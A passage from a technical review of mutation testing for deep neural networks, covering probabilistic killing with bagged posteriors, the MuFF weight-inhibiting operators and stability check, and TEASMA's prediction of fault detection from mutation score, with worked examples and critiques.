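Step 5 is meant to account for this. It uses bagging, which creates new pools by drawing instances from the old ones with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Each pair of resampled pools gives its own posterior. With $B$ such pairs, the final estimate is

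$$p^*(\pi) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} p(\pi \mid k_b),$$

where $k_b$ is the number of kills with pair $b$. As Huggins and Miller (2019) explain in *Robust Inference and Model Criticism Using Bagged Posteriors*, this is only an average of standard posteriors and needs no new algorithm. Tambon and colleagues set $B$ to 100.

For the mutant with 18.57% of its data deleted, the bagged posterior had a mean of 0.8 and a credible interval 0.4 wide. Without bagging, 80 kills in 100 would have given a 95% interval only about 0.16 wide. The wider interval reflects the uncertainty better, but bagging can only reuse the instances in the pool, and a small pool may be unrepresentative.

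One bad case in the replication package is the digit classifier trained with 3.12% of the labels in one class wrong. Across 30 different pools of 25 instances, the estimated kill rate had a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.99. But repeating the calculation on any one pool gave nearly the same estimate each time, with an interval only about 0.05 wide on average. The bagged posteriors from these small pools also understated the uncertainty, with an average variance of 0.005, compared with 0.017 for the full pool of 200.

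### From a probability to a verdict

A posterior still does not say whether to count the mutant as killed. Tambon and colleagues compare it with two ideal cases, one in which every sample gives a kill and one in which none does. They measure how far apart two distributions are with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For beta distributions with parameters $(\alpha_1, \beta_1)$ and $(\alpha_2, \beta_2)$,

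$$H(P,Q) = \sqrt{1-\frac{B\!\left(\frac{\alpha_1+\alpha_2}{2},\frac{\beta_1+\beta_2}{2}\right)}{\sqrt{B(\alpha_1,\beta_1)\,B(\alpha_2,\beta_2)}}}, \qquad R = \frac{H(P, Q_{\text{none}})}{H(P, Q_{\text{all}})}.$$

A ratio $R$ above 1 means the posterior is closer to a certain kill. Values from 0.97 to 1.03 count as negligible evidence either way. Above that, the evidence for a kill is weak up to 1.09, medium up to 1.15, strong up to 1.22 and very strong beyond. The same steps apply in reverse below 0.97, ending at 0.82, roughly the highest ratio for any unmutated network. The steps in between are modeled on the conventional levels of Cohen's $d$, and Tambon and colleagues concede that they may seem arbitrary.

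The tester picks a threshold for $R$, and the mutation score is the share of mutants above it. The paper suggests 1.15 as a conservative choice. If the evidence is inconclusive, the mutant counts as alive by default.

For 14 kills in 20 samples, the two ideal posteriors are Beta(1, 21) and Beta(21, 1). The observed posterior's distances from them are 0.999 and 0.910, so $R$ is about 1.10, which is medium evidence of a kill. With 70 kills in 100 samples, $R$ falls to 1.00 and the evidence becomes negligible, even though the kill rate is the same and the tester knows it more precisely. A narrower posterior overlaps less with both ideals, so both distances approach 1, and so does their ratio. The scale therefore suits only the number of samples for which its designers chose it. It is also strict, since with 100 samples and no bagging, a mutant needs at least 95 kills to reach 1.15.

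### Results on three models

The evaluation used three of DeepCrime's systems: the digit classifier, the film recommender and the gaze system. The paper's abstract mentions eight mutation operators, but the paper lists nine. Seven come from DeepCrime. The other two alter trained models, one by adding noise to weights and the other by disabling neurons. Tambon and colleagues trained 200 instances for each model and pre-training setting. They printed the results for two operators per model, which cover 28 settings. The table compares the single test on DeepCrime's instances with the conservative threshold for $R$.

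| Model and mutation | Settings | Killed by the single test | $R$ of at least 1.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, training data deleted | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Digits, activation function replaced | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Films, training data deleted | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Films, rare classes reduced | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gaze, training data deleted | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Gaze, labels changed | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The single test counted 15 mutants as killed and the conservative rule counted seven, which lowers the mutation score from 0.54 to 0.25. Of the eight no longer counted, two had weak evidence of a kill and six had a ratio between 0.99 and 1.00. Tambon (2024) puts the share of kills that lack support at 25% in his doctoral thesis, *Who Tests the Testers?*, but six of the 15 kills is 40%.

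The contradiction on the digit classifier disappears, because deleting 9.29% and 12.38% of the data now both give a ratio of 1.00. The method also distinguishes between mutants that get the same verdict from a single test. On the gaze system, the single test did not kill the mutants with 3.12%, 6.25% and 9.38% of one band's labels changed. Their ratios were 0.74, 0.95 and 1.00 respectively, so only the mutant with 3.12% changed behaved like an unmutated network.

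When the operator deleted 3.1%, 9.29% and 12.38% of the gaze system's training data, the ratios were 0.94, 0.72 and 0.95. Oddly, the middle setting looked as harmless as no mutation. Either losing data affects this model irregularly, or 200 instances are still too few to rank its mutants.

The extra work made no difference for many other mutants. Tambon reports that some operators, including those that altered the trained gaze model, gave narrow posteriors close to 0 or 1. The single test would almost always have given the same answer for these mutants, but the tester can't know that in advance.

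### How many instances are enough

Tambon and colleagues tested how large a pool must be by drawing groups of 25 to 190 instances from their 200, with 30 groups of each size, and comparing the estimates. The variation between groups fell steadily as the groups grew. Mutations of medium strength needed the most instances, as expected, since a kill rate near one half varies most from sample to sample. Tambon and colleagues conclude that the error is relatively small from about 100 instances and negligible towards 190.

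The second figure is too optimistic. Any two groups of 190 drawn from the same 200 share at least 180 instances, so their estimates are necessarily similar. For a simple average, this overlap would reduce the variation to less than a quarter of that between independently trained groups. The figure for 100 instances is less affected, because two such groups share only about half their members.

Training 200 instances instead of 20 takes ten times as long. DeepCrime's experiment on five systems used 13,400 mutated models and would have needed 134,000. The calculations afterwards take about a minute per mutant. A tester could save much of the training time by starting with 20 or 30 instances and training more only for borderline mutants. However, estimates from pools of 25 varied widely, so a small pool may not be enough to identify which mutants are borderline. Even average accuracy can take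 more than 20 instances to stabilise, as Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) found in *MUFF* for some of DeepCrime's mutants, mainly on the gaze system.

### Verdicts that change with the test set

Adding test inputs can also undo a statistical kill, and a larger pool does not fix this inconsistency. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) observed it in *New Formulation of DNN Statistical Mutation Killing for Ensuring Monotonicity*, using 20 digit classifiers and 20 mutants with a changed batch size. As they enlarged the test set in steps of 100 images, the verdict sometimes went from killed back to alive, for example between 800 and 900 images.

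One proposal is to test each input separately. If 17 of 20 original models and 11 of 20 mutated models classify an image correctly, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.082, and the image does not kill the mutant. With 18 correct original models, the p-value is 0.031, and the image does kill it. One such image is enough to kill the mutant, so adding images to the test set cannot reverse that verdict. To compare test sets that kill the same mutants, the tester counts the killing inputs in each set.

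Kim and colleagues have not yet evaluated the rule. Because it checks each image separately, it runs the same risk of false alarms as the rule that Lu and colleagues use for object detectors. Under the proposal, the tester can require several killing inputs instead of one, which would reduce that risk. The verdict would still depend on which 20 instances the tester trained, but the probabilistic framework accepts any yes-or-no killing rule, so a tester could combine it with this one.

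### How large a difference counts as a fault

With a large enough pool, two testers using probabilistic mutation testing get similar results for the same mutant, but those results still depend on how many instances go into each test. If accuracies are normally distributed, raising the number from 20 to 200 would increase the kill rate for the 9.29% deletion from 45% to nearly 80% and cut the rate for the 3.1% deletion from 13% to about 1%. As samples grow, the verdict depends increasingly on whether the mutant's true effect size exceeds DeepCrime's minimum of 0.5, which is a convention.

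As with any rule based on Cohen's $d$, a mutant can be killed consistently even if its accuracy drops only trivially. The digit classifier's accuracy has a standard deviation of only 0.06 percentage points, so the effect size of 1.63 for deleting 30.93% of its training data corresponds to a drop of roughly 0.1 points, or ten more errors in 10,000 images.

A team that knows how large a drop in performance matters can build that threshold into the killing rule, for example by requiring average accuracy to fall by at least half a percentage point. The same Bayesian calculation would then estimate how often a sample shows a drop that large. For the digit classifier with nearly a third of its training data missing, samples would probably almost never show one.

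## MuFF and the stability of mutants made from trained weights

Training 200 copies of every mutant is too slow for most models. Post-training mutation is faster because a tool can change finished weights in seconds, but its results depend on chance. The starting weights come from one random training run, and most operators then add a random choice of their own. For example, the gaze system from the DeepCrime experiments has a layer of 500 neurons. An operator that blocks 1% of them blocks five, and there are about 255 billion ways to pick those five. The effect on the model ranges from slight to ruinous, depending on which five are blocked.

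Kim and colleagues measured how much these random choices matter in DeepMutation++, and in 2025 they released MuFF, a tool meant to control them.

### How often instances of one mutant disagree

The experiments used four of DeepCrime's systems, which classify digits, recognise speakers, estimate gaze and steer a simulated car. Kim and colleagues first applied each DeepMutation++ operator 20 times to a single trained original, at its default setting. They then applied it once to each of 20 separately trained originals. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of inputs on which the 20 instances from one original disagreed, and the second is the same percentage for the instances from 20 originals. A dash means the tool failed to run.

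| Operator | Digits | Speakers | Gaze | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fuzzing | 0.28, 1.11 | 8.63, 12.81 | 70.52, 80.72 | 33.24, 31.31 |
| Weight shuffling | 67.11, 77.11 | 81.21, 76.47 | 98.04, 98.65 | 74.62, 50.71 |
| Neuron effect blocking | 33.07, 12.46 | 70.17, 47.45 | 91.90, 96.33 | 30.74, 47.47 |
| Neuron activation inverse | 99.97, 96.67 | 100, 88.43 | 98.30, 98.69 | 46.27, 62.36 |
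| Neuron switch | 79.33, 61.86 | 45.27, 83.06 | 94.91, 98.52 | 42.12, 55.33 |
| Layer removal | 0, 0.99 | – | – | 27.28, 26.70 |
| Layer addition | 99.88, 99.98 | – | – | 99.98, 100 |
| Layer duplication | 0, 0.99 | 5.67, 10.46 | – | 27.57, 26.45 |

The average is about 57% in both experiments, so starting from a single original model removes almost none of the disagreement. The operators' random choices are enough to produce it.

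These rates overstate how erratic a typical instance is. The rate of 100% on the speaker system, which has only five possible answers, suggests that an input counts toward the rate if even one of the 20 instances differs from the rest. If each instance independently gave an odd answer on 5% of inputs, about 64% of inputs would get an odd answer from at least one instance.

Layer removal on the digit classifier gives a baseline because it can remove only the dropout layers, which do nothing after training. The 20 mutant instances it makes from one original network are therefore identical. With 20 originals, the rate of 0.99% is the disagreement between unmutated networks. Gaussian fuzzing barely raises this rate, while neuron activation inverse raises it to 97%.

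### How many instances an average needs

Instances can disagree on many inputs and still have similar accuracies, and statistical killing uses only the accuracies. Kim and colleagues therefore also counted how many instances it takes to pin down a mutant's average accuracy. They used the relative standard error, which is the uncertainty of the average divided by the average itself. If $n$ instances have a mean accuracy $\bar a$ and a standard deviation $s$, then

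$$\text{RSE} = \frac{s}{\bar a\sqrt{n}}.$$

A mutant counted as stable if the relative standard error of its instances' mean accuracy was below 5%. Suppose a mutant's instances average 50% accuracy with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The relative standard error is 8.9% with 20 instances, 5.2% with 60 and 4.5% with 80, so the mutant counts as stable with 80 instances but not with 60.

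The number of instances needed varied with the system, the operator and the share of weights or neurons changed. Mutants of the digit and speaker models needed relatively few. Most mutants of the gaze and steering models were still unstable after 100 instances, possibly because those networks have less redundancy, so damage in one place has a larger effect. A tester who picks a number in advance, such as DeepCrime's 20, will therefore often train or generate too few instances.

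### Weakening weights instead of flipping them

Kim and colleagues suspected that the existing operators change the model too drastically. Blocking a neuron removes its effect entirely, and inverting its activation reverses that effect. Gaussian fuzzing is less drastic, but DeepMutation++ implements it by multiplying each chosen weight by $1 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise centred on zero. When $\varepsilon$ falls below −1, the weight changes sign. The tool also clips every mutated weight to between −1 and 1, which may leave some mutants too close to the original to kill.

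MuFF's two operators only shrink weights. Each has a ratio $\rho$, the share of weights or neurons to change, and an inhibition factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. A chosen weight $w$ becomes

$$w' = w(1-\lambda).$$

Weight Inhibitor shrinks individual weights picked at random from the whole network, while Neuron Inhibitor picks neurons and shrinks their outgoing weights. No weight can change sign or grow, so the operators need no limit on weight size. At $\lambda = 1$ the chosen weights become zero, as in neuron effect blocking.

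A network with three inputs, two hidden neurons and two possible answers, P and Q, is small enough to mutate by hand. The inputs are 4, 1 and 1. Hidden neuron A has the incoming weights 0.5, −1 and 2, so its output is 3. Hidden neuron B has the incoming weights 1, 2 and −1, so its output is 5. A's outgoing weights are 1 to P and −0.5 to Q, and B's are 0.2 to P and 1 to Q. P's score is 3 × 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 4, and Q's is 3 × (−0.5) + 5 × 1 = 3.5, so the network's answer is P.

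The network has ten weights. With $\rho = 0.1$, Weight Inhibitor changes one of them, and with $\rho = 0.5$, Neuron Inhibitor changes one of the two hidden neurons. The table shows some possible results for $\lambda = 0.2$.

| Random choice | New weights | P | Q | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mutation | – | 4 | 3.5 | P |
| Weight Inhibitor picks A's weight of 2 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 3.7 | Q |
| Weight Inhibitor picks A's weight of −1 | −0.8 | 4.2 | 3.4 | P |
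| Neuron Inhibitor picks A | 0.8 and −0.4 | 3.4 | 3.8 | Q |
| Neuron Inhibitor picks B | 0.16 and 0.8 | 3.8 | 2.5 | P |

The answer depends on which weight or neuron the operator randomly picks, as with the older operators, but the inhibitors add fine control over the size of the change. If Neuron Inhibitor picks A with $\lambda = 0.1$, the scores are 3.7 and 3.65 and the answer stays P, but it switches to Q once $\lambda$ passes about 0.11.

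### The search and the stability check

MuFF looks for the smallest $\lambda$ at which a set of data still kills the mutant. It uses binary search, as DeepCrime does, but checks each mutant for stability before it asks whether the data kills it:

1. Set $\lambda$ to the middle of the current range, which starts as 0 to 1.
2. Apply the operator once to each of 20 trained originals, which gives 20 mutant instances.
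3. Measure their accuracy and compute the relative standard error over all instances so far.
4. If it is 5% or more, go back to step 2 and add 20 more instances, up to a total of 100.
5. If the mutant is still unstable at 100, discard it and search the lower half of the range. If it is stable and killed, save it and search the lower half. If it is stable and survives, search the upper half.
6. Stop when the range is narrower than 0.0005.

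For example, if the mutant at 0.5 is unstable, MuFF tries 0.25. If the mutant at 0.25 survives, it tries 0.375, and if the data kills that mutant, it tries 0.3125. Searching lower after an unstable mutant assumes that smaller changes behave more predictably, which seems reasonable because a mutant with a tiny $\lambda$ is almost the original. Narrowing the range to 0.0005 takes 11 steps, which require between 220 and 1,100 mutant instances. The mutants need no training, but the 20 original models do.

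The check ensures that the average accuracy is known to within a few percent, but another tester could still get a different verdict. A mutant that still averages 99% on the digits can't fail the check with 20 instances, because accuracy is capped at 100% and so can't vary enough around that average. The digit classifier trained without 9.29% of its data would have a relative standard error of roughly 0.01%, yet in Tambon and colleagues' experiment the killing test killed it in only 45% of samples.

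The search makes this problem worse because it closes in on the boundary between killed and surviving mutants, where a new set of instances may well change the result. A boundary located to within 0.0005 is more precise than 20 instances can support. MuFF could reduce the problem by adding instances until the kill rate, rather than the accuracy, stabilizes. Post-training mutants take so little compute that this is practical, although reusing the same 20 originals would leave out part of the variation.

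### Stability compared

To compare the tools, Kim and colleagues ran the same search with DeepMutation++'s operators, which gives the tool an advantage it does not normally have. The table shows the average number of instances needed for a stable mutant. The lowest possible value is 20, and a mutant that was still unstable at 100 instances counts as 120.

| Operator | Digits | Speakers | Gaze | Steering |
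|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight Inhibitor | 20 | 20 | 22 | 21 |
| Neuron Inhibitor | 20 | 20 | 23 | 29 |
| Gaussian fuzzing | 20 | 20 | 26 | 84 |
| Weight shuffling | 28 | 25 | 77 | 98 |
| Neuron effect blocking | 21 | 23 | 70 | 98 |
| Neuron activation inverse | 46 | 27 | 96 | 105 |
| Neuron switch | 22 | 25 | 78 | 93 |
| Layer removal | 20 | – | – | 20 |
| Layer addition | 56 | – | – | 120 |
| Layer duplication | 20 | 20 | – | 20 |

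The inhibitors made little difference to stability on the digit and speaker tasks, where several older operators were already stable. On the steering task, they needed about a quarter to a third as many mutant instances as Gaussian fuzzing to give stable results. Layer removal and layer duplication were just as stable, but the training data never killed their mutants.

The improvement is less clear for individual predictions. Across 20 original models, mutant instances disagreed on an average of 23% of inputs for Weight Inhibitor, 22% for Neuron Inhibitor and 31% for Gaussian fuzzing. When all 20 instances came from one original model, the average fell to 14% for Weight Inhibitor but rose to 30% for Neuron Inhibitor, slightly above the 28% for fuzzing.

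For DeepCrime, Kim and colleagues checked only the first 20 instances of each mutant, because each additional one must be trained from scratch. For the digit model, only removing an activation function produced unstable mutants, at a quarter of the settings tried. For the speaker recogniser, replacing the loss function produced an unstable mutant at 92% of settings. For the gaze model, 13 operators had at least one unstable setting.

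### Sensitivity and time compared

Kim and colleagues measured sensitivity (how far the mutation score falls on a weakened test set) using DeepCrime's weak and strong test sets. The figures for DeepCrime and DeepMutation++ are averages over the operators that produced stable mutants killable by the training data.

| System | Weight Inhibitor | Neuron Inhibitor | DeepCrime | DeepMutation++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
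| Digits | 100% | 100% | 85% | 20% |
| Speakers | 83% | 100% | 47% | 7% |
| Gaze | 19% | 39% | 26% | 1% |
| Steering | 78% | 100% | 50% | 40% |

MuFF's sensitivity averages 77% over the four systems, compared with 52% for DeepCrime and 17% for DeepMutation++. MuFF's average is 25 points higher than DeepCrime's, although Ahmed and colleagues describe its sensitivity as comparable but slightly lower.

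The averages favor MuFF, though, because they combine DeepCrime's best operators with its worst, such as making two classes overlap, which had a sensitivity of 0 on both the digits and steering. On every system, at least one DeepCrime operator matched or beat both inhibitors. Lowering the learning rate, for instance, reached 51% on gaze. Kim and colleagues also chose Weight Inhibitor's ratio of 0.05 after trying five values on these same systems and finding that small ratios generally gave higher sensitivity.

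A sensitivity of 100% can also have more than one cause. Kim and colleagues count the sensitivity as perfect if the search finds usable mutants with the training data and the strong test set but none with the weak set. That is fair when the weak set kills no mutants, as happened on the digits. In the trials with different ratios, however, some perfect scores on gaze and steering arose because no candidate mutant was stable when the weak set guided the search. Accuracy on a small or unusual test set may vary more between instances, and this variation is a different weakness from missing a fault.

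DeepMutation++'s low figures are informative because this comparison used the same search and killing rule for each tool, whereas the earlier comparison with DeepCrime used a different scoring formula for each. Shuffling weights, blocking neurons and inverting activations never exceeded 3%, but Gaussian fuzzing reached 97% on the digits. Part of MuFF's advantage therefore comes from having a setting that a search can adjust finely, and an older operator with such a setting can sometimes do nearly as well.

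MuFF took an average of 339 seconds per mutant, about 61 times faster than DeepCrime, which took 20,545 seconds, or nearly six hours. The gap depends on how long the network takes to train. MuFF was only six times faster on the digit network but 132 times faster on the gaze network. DeepMutation++, which applies an operator once with no search or stability check, took 23 seconds, so those two steps make MuFF about 15 times slower.

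### Sensitive mutants that imitate no known fault

DeepCrime's mutants might have been highly sensitive because they imitate real faults or because they are introduced before training. MuFF's operators do neither, yet they score higher on sensitivity. Developers do not, for example, accidentally shrink a random 5% of a trained model's weights. High sensitivity is therefore weak evidence that mutants resemble the faults developers make.

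The choice of weak test sets may explain much of the result. The inhibitors' hardest mutants change the weights only slightly, which mainly affects borderline inputs, and the weak sets for the two classifiers contain almost no such inputs.

Kim and colleagues also compared activation patterns inside the mutated networks, using a tenth of the test inputs. Mutants from the same MuFF operator had similar patterns, which were quite different from those of DeepCrime's mutants. They present this as a sign that MuFF adds a distinct class of mutants. But DeepCrime's mutants are the ones modelled on reported faults, so the difference is, if anything, a reason to doubt that MuFF's mutants behave like such faults.

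No published comparison with real faults settles the matter. Ahmed and colleagues left MuFF out of their 2025 comparison because it had only two operators and was an unreviewed preprint. *TensorMutation* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2026) left it out again because it had still not passed peer review. *Learning Model Mutations From Faults in Deep Learning* (2026) argues more broadly that it is hard to capture the diversity of real faults with any fixed set of post-training operators. MuFF has the smallest such set, with one way of changing a weight and two ways of choosing which weights to change.

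## TEASMA's test of mutation score and coverage as predictors of faults

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues tested whether artificial mutants can still predict how many of a model's faults a test set finds. They used DeepMutation++, whose mutants, like MuFF's, do not imitate known faults. Their method, TEASMA, uses a model's training data to learn how the mutation score of a set of images relates to how many faults the set exposes. It then applies that relationship to new test sets. They also ran TEASMA with three coverage measures in place of the mutation score, which allows a direct comparison between mutation score and coverage.

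TEASMA is meant to save labelling work. A tester collects unlabelled images, and TEASMA predicts what share of the model's faults those images would expose. People label the images only if the predicted share is high enough. TEASMA can compute the mutation score without labels because it counts a kill whenever a mutant classifies an image differently from the original model.

### Counting faults by grouping wrong answers

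Since many wrong answers can share one cause, TEASMA estimates the number of causes with a procedure from Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*:

1. Run the model on labelled images and collect the ones it misclassifies.
2. Pass each of these through VGG-16, a network already trained on millions of photographs, and record 512 numbers that describe features such as shapes and colours. Add the correct class and the class the model chose.
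3. Compress these numbers into fewer dimensions and look for dense groups of similar images. Discard any image that belongs to no group.
4. Treat each group, called a cluster, as one fault.

A test set detects a fault if it contains at least one image from that cluster. If $F$ is the set of faults, the fault detection rate of a test set $T$ is

$$\text{FDR}(T) = \frac{|\{f \in F : \text{some } t \in T \text{ belongs to the cluster of } f\}|}{|F|}.$$

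Suppose a model has four clusters. A test set with 12 misclassified images from one cluster has a detection rate of 0.25, while a set with three misclassified images, each from a different cluster, has a rate of 0.75.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked the clusters by retraining two CIFAR-10 models. For each of a model's ten largest clusters, they added 85% of the cluster's images to the training data, retrained the model and tested it on the other 15% and on the other clusters. The original models had misclassified all of these images. The retrained models correctly classified 67% and 69% of the held-out images from the same cluster, and 28% and 30% of the images in other clusters.

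The gap of about 39 points is good evidence that images in a cluster have something in common, but weaker evidence that they share a single cause inside the network, because training on any group of similar images should improve the network's performance on others like them. The check also covered only the largest clusters, and most clusters are small.

The number of clusters depends on settings such as the minimum cluster size. Both studies used a LeNet-5 model on MNIST. Aghababaeyan and colleagues' model misclassified 9,270 images, which formed 85 clusters. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues' model was more accurate and misclassified about 2,400 training images, yet these formed 307 clusters. A detection rate can rank test sets for one model under one clustering, but it is not an absolute count of the model's faults.

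### From a score to a detection rate

TEASMA first works entirely on the training set, where the labels are known:

1. Find the fault clusters among the misclassified training images.
2. Draw 300 random samples of training images of one size, and compute the adequacy score and the fault detection rate of each.
3. Repeat with larger and smaller samples until the detection rates run from below 0.05 to above 0.95.
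4. Fit a curve that predicts the detection rate from the score. TEASMA tries a straight line, a quadratic, an exponential and a regression tree, which splits the scores into ranges and predicts one value for each. It keeps the best fit.

To judge a new test set, TEASMA computes its score with the same mutants and reads the predicted detection rate off the curve.

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues generated the mutants with DeepMutation++ at its default settings. They applied the tool's two usual filters and also removed any mutant that no training image could kill. In a trial on MNIST, scoring the same samples took 49 minutes with DeepMutation++ and over 123 hours with DeepCrime.

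Two of the coverage measures were the distance and likelihood versions of surprise coverage. The third, input distribution coverage, is computed without the model under test. A separate network compresses each image into a short list of numbers (6 for MNIST, 64 for ImageNet), and the measure is based on how many combinations of these values the test images cover.

The experiment covered eight combinations of a model and an image dataset. The smallest dataset was MNIST, and the largest was ImageNet, with 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The last two columns show rank correlations between mutation score and fault detection rate over all samples of training images. A rank correlation is 1 if both measures rank the samples in the same order and 0 if their rankings are unrelated.

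| Images and model | Accuracy: training, test | Faults | Class score | Any-input score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 96%, 96% | 307 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10, eight-layer network | 94%, 85% | 354 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 97%, 89% | 191 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes), LeNet-4 | 94%, 90% | 512 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| SVHN (house numbers), LeNet-5 | 94%, 87% | 607 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
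| SVHN, VGG16 | 97%, 93% | 590 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), ResNet152 | 89%, 79% | 718 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| ImageNet, InceptionV3 | 89%, 77% | 3,118 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

The correlation depended strongly on the formula for the mutation score. It was at least 0.98 on every model for DeepMutation's class score, which counts kills class by class. It ranged from 0.45 to 0.92 for the any-input score, which counts a mutant as killed if at least one image kills it. For the average score, which is the mean share of mutants that an image kills, it was below 0.1 on every model.

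The any-input score probably does worst on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet because it can take too few distinct values. With 50 mutants, it is based on at most 50 kills, whereas the class score is based on up to 500 on a ten-class problem and 50,000 on ImageNet. Once a sample has killed every mutant, the any-input score stays at 1, even though larger samples still find new faults.

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues used the class score from then on. They also looked for a subset of the mutation operators that would do better, but found none with a significantly higher correlation than the full set.

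### Why 0.8 can mean 0.2 or 0.8

A high rank correlation shows only that the mutation score and the fault detection rate rise together. The shape of the curve relating them varied a great deal between models. A mutation score of 0.8 corresponded to a detection rate of about 0.8 for LeNet-4 on Fashion-MNIST, but only about 0.2 for VGG16 on house numbers.

A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose that a share $a$ of all images can kill any given class of a mutant, and a share $b$ can expose any given fault. A random sample of $n$ images then has, on average, a score $S$ and a detection rate $D$ of

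$$S = 1-(1-a)^n, \qquad D = 1-(1-b)^n \approx 1-(1-S)^{b/a}.$$

If killing a mutant is as easy as finding a fault, $b/a$ is 1 and a score of 0.8 corresponds to a detection rate of 0.8. If finding a fault is seven times as rare as killing a mutant, the same score corresponds to a detection rate of about 0.2.

VGG16 misclassified about 2,200 of its 73,257 training images, and these formed 590 clusters, so the average cluster holds at most four images. On Fashion-MNIST, the average cluster holds up to seven of the 60,000 training images. VGG16's faults are therefore roughly twice as rare, so most of the sevenfold difference would have to come from mutants that are easier to kill.

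A tester therefore can't adopt a general rule such as "stop at 0.8". Testers have to fit the curve to the model under test and, according to Abbasishahkoo and colleagues, refit it whenever the model changes. Surprise coverage has a similar problem. Samples that exposed nearly every fault had a distance-based surprise coverage below 0.4 on two models and close to 1 only on ImageNet.

### Predictions on the test data

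Abbasishahkoo and colleagues then drew random samples of many sizes from each model's test set and compared the predicted detection rates with the actual ones. The table gives the root mean square error, an average error that gives extra weight to large misses. An error of 0.09 means that if TEASMA predicts a detection rate of 0.70, the actual rate is typically between about 0.61 and 0.79.

| Images and model | Mutation score | Surprise coverage, distance | Input distribution coverage |
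|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, eight-layer network | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-4 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| SVHN, LeNet-5 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| SVHN, VGG16 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet152 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| ImageNet, InceptionV3 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Average given in the paper | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

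Mutation score had the smallest error on six of the eight models. (The eight figures for surprise coverage average 0.16, but the paper reports 0.17.) The paper left likelihood-based surprise coverage out of this comparison because it did so badly. On two models, the actual detection rates were about eight times the predicted ones.

Mutation score is more accurate but slower. TEASMA ran about five times longer with it than with distance-based surprise coverage, and about eight times longer than with input distribution coverage. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues recommend mutation score for critical systems, such as self-driving cars, and input distribution coverage where speed matters more.

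The method also gives each prediction a 95% interval, but these intervals are probably too narrow. They are based on the training data, where the error for the MNIST model was 0.03, which suggests an interval of roughly 0.06 either side of the prediction. On the test data, the error for that model was 0.12.

The errors were larger partly because of how the study defined the actual detection rate. It assigned each misclassified test image to the nearest cluster from the training data, then ignored every cluster that received no test image, so the full test set always has a detection rate of 1. For MNIST, 10,000 test images therefore expose every fault that counts, whereas 10,000 training images would expose only about three quarters of the 307 clusters. This makes the predictions too low, and the mutation score did underestimate the detection rate on seven of the eight models.

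The definition also hides gaps that an adequacy criterion should reveal. A test set that contains no crossed sevens cannot be penalized for missing them. If the training data contains none either, they have no cluster, and any crossed seven that turns up later counts towards the known fault it most resembles.

### How much of the result is size

TEASMA's samples differ in size by design, because the procedure draws more images to get a higher detection rate. More images also kill more mutants, so the mutation score and the detection rate would rise together even if the score were no help in choosing which images to include.

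In the simplified case above, for example, every sample of a given size has the same expected score and expected detection rate, yet a plot across sizes would show a smooth curve and a rank correlation near 1.

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues report no baseline that predicts the detection rate from size alone, but their fault counts are enough to calculate how well one would do on the training data. Let a random sample of a given size detect fault $i$ with probability $p_i$. Detecting one fault makes detecting another slightly less likely, if anything, because it uses up images. With $|F|$ faults, the variance of the detection rate between samples of that size is then at most

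$$\frac{1}{|F|^2}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{4|F|},$$

since $p(1-p)$ is never more than a quarter. A tester who always predicted the average detection rate for a sample's size would therefore have an error of at most $1/(2\sqrt{|F|})$, however large or small the clusters are.

| Images and model | Largest possible error from size alone | Error from mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.029 | 0.03 |
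| CIFAR-10, eight-layer network | 0.027 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 0.036 | 0.04 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-4 | 0.022 | 0.05 |
| SVHN, LeNet-5 | 0.020 | 0.03 |
| SVHN, VGG16 | 0.021 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet152 | 0.019 | 0.03 |
| ImageNet, InceptionV3 | 0.009 | 0.01 |

For all eight models, counting the images would have predicted the detection rate on the training data at least as well as the mutation score did, without needing any mutants. The coverage measures had errors of 0.01 to 0.03, about what one would expect from measures that mostly track the number of images.

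The average score fits this explanation. It is the only one of the three formulas that does not grow with sample size, and the only one that shows no correlation. It may still be useful for comparing sets of equal size, because sample sizes that vary this much hide whatever else the score might measure.

The formula for the class score gives another reason for doubt. As written, it counts a mutant as killed by an image only if the original model classifies the image correctly, but an image exposes a fault only if the original model misclassifies it. No image can do both, so a correlation of 0.99 comes from larger samples containing more images of each kind.

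The evidence for mutation score is stronger on the test data. Models make more mistakes on new images, so a curve based on test set size alone would predict too few detected faults. Input distribution coverage has the same weakness because it does not depend on the model, and it underestimated the detection rate on all eight models. Mutation score had half the average error of input distribution coverage. Unfamiliar images tend to lie closer to the decision boundary, where mutants change more answers, so mutation score rises on test data along with the number of mistakes.

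This is information about the model that test set size does not provide. But a tester might get the same information with less work by counting the images on which the model has low confidence, and the study did not compare mutation score with such a count.

### The same problem in ordinary software

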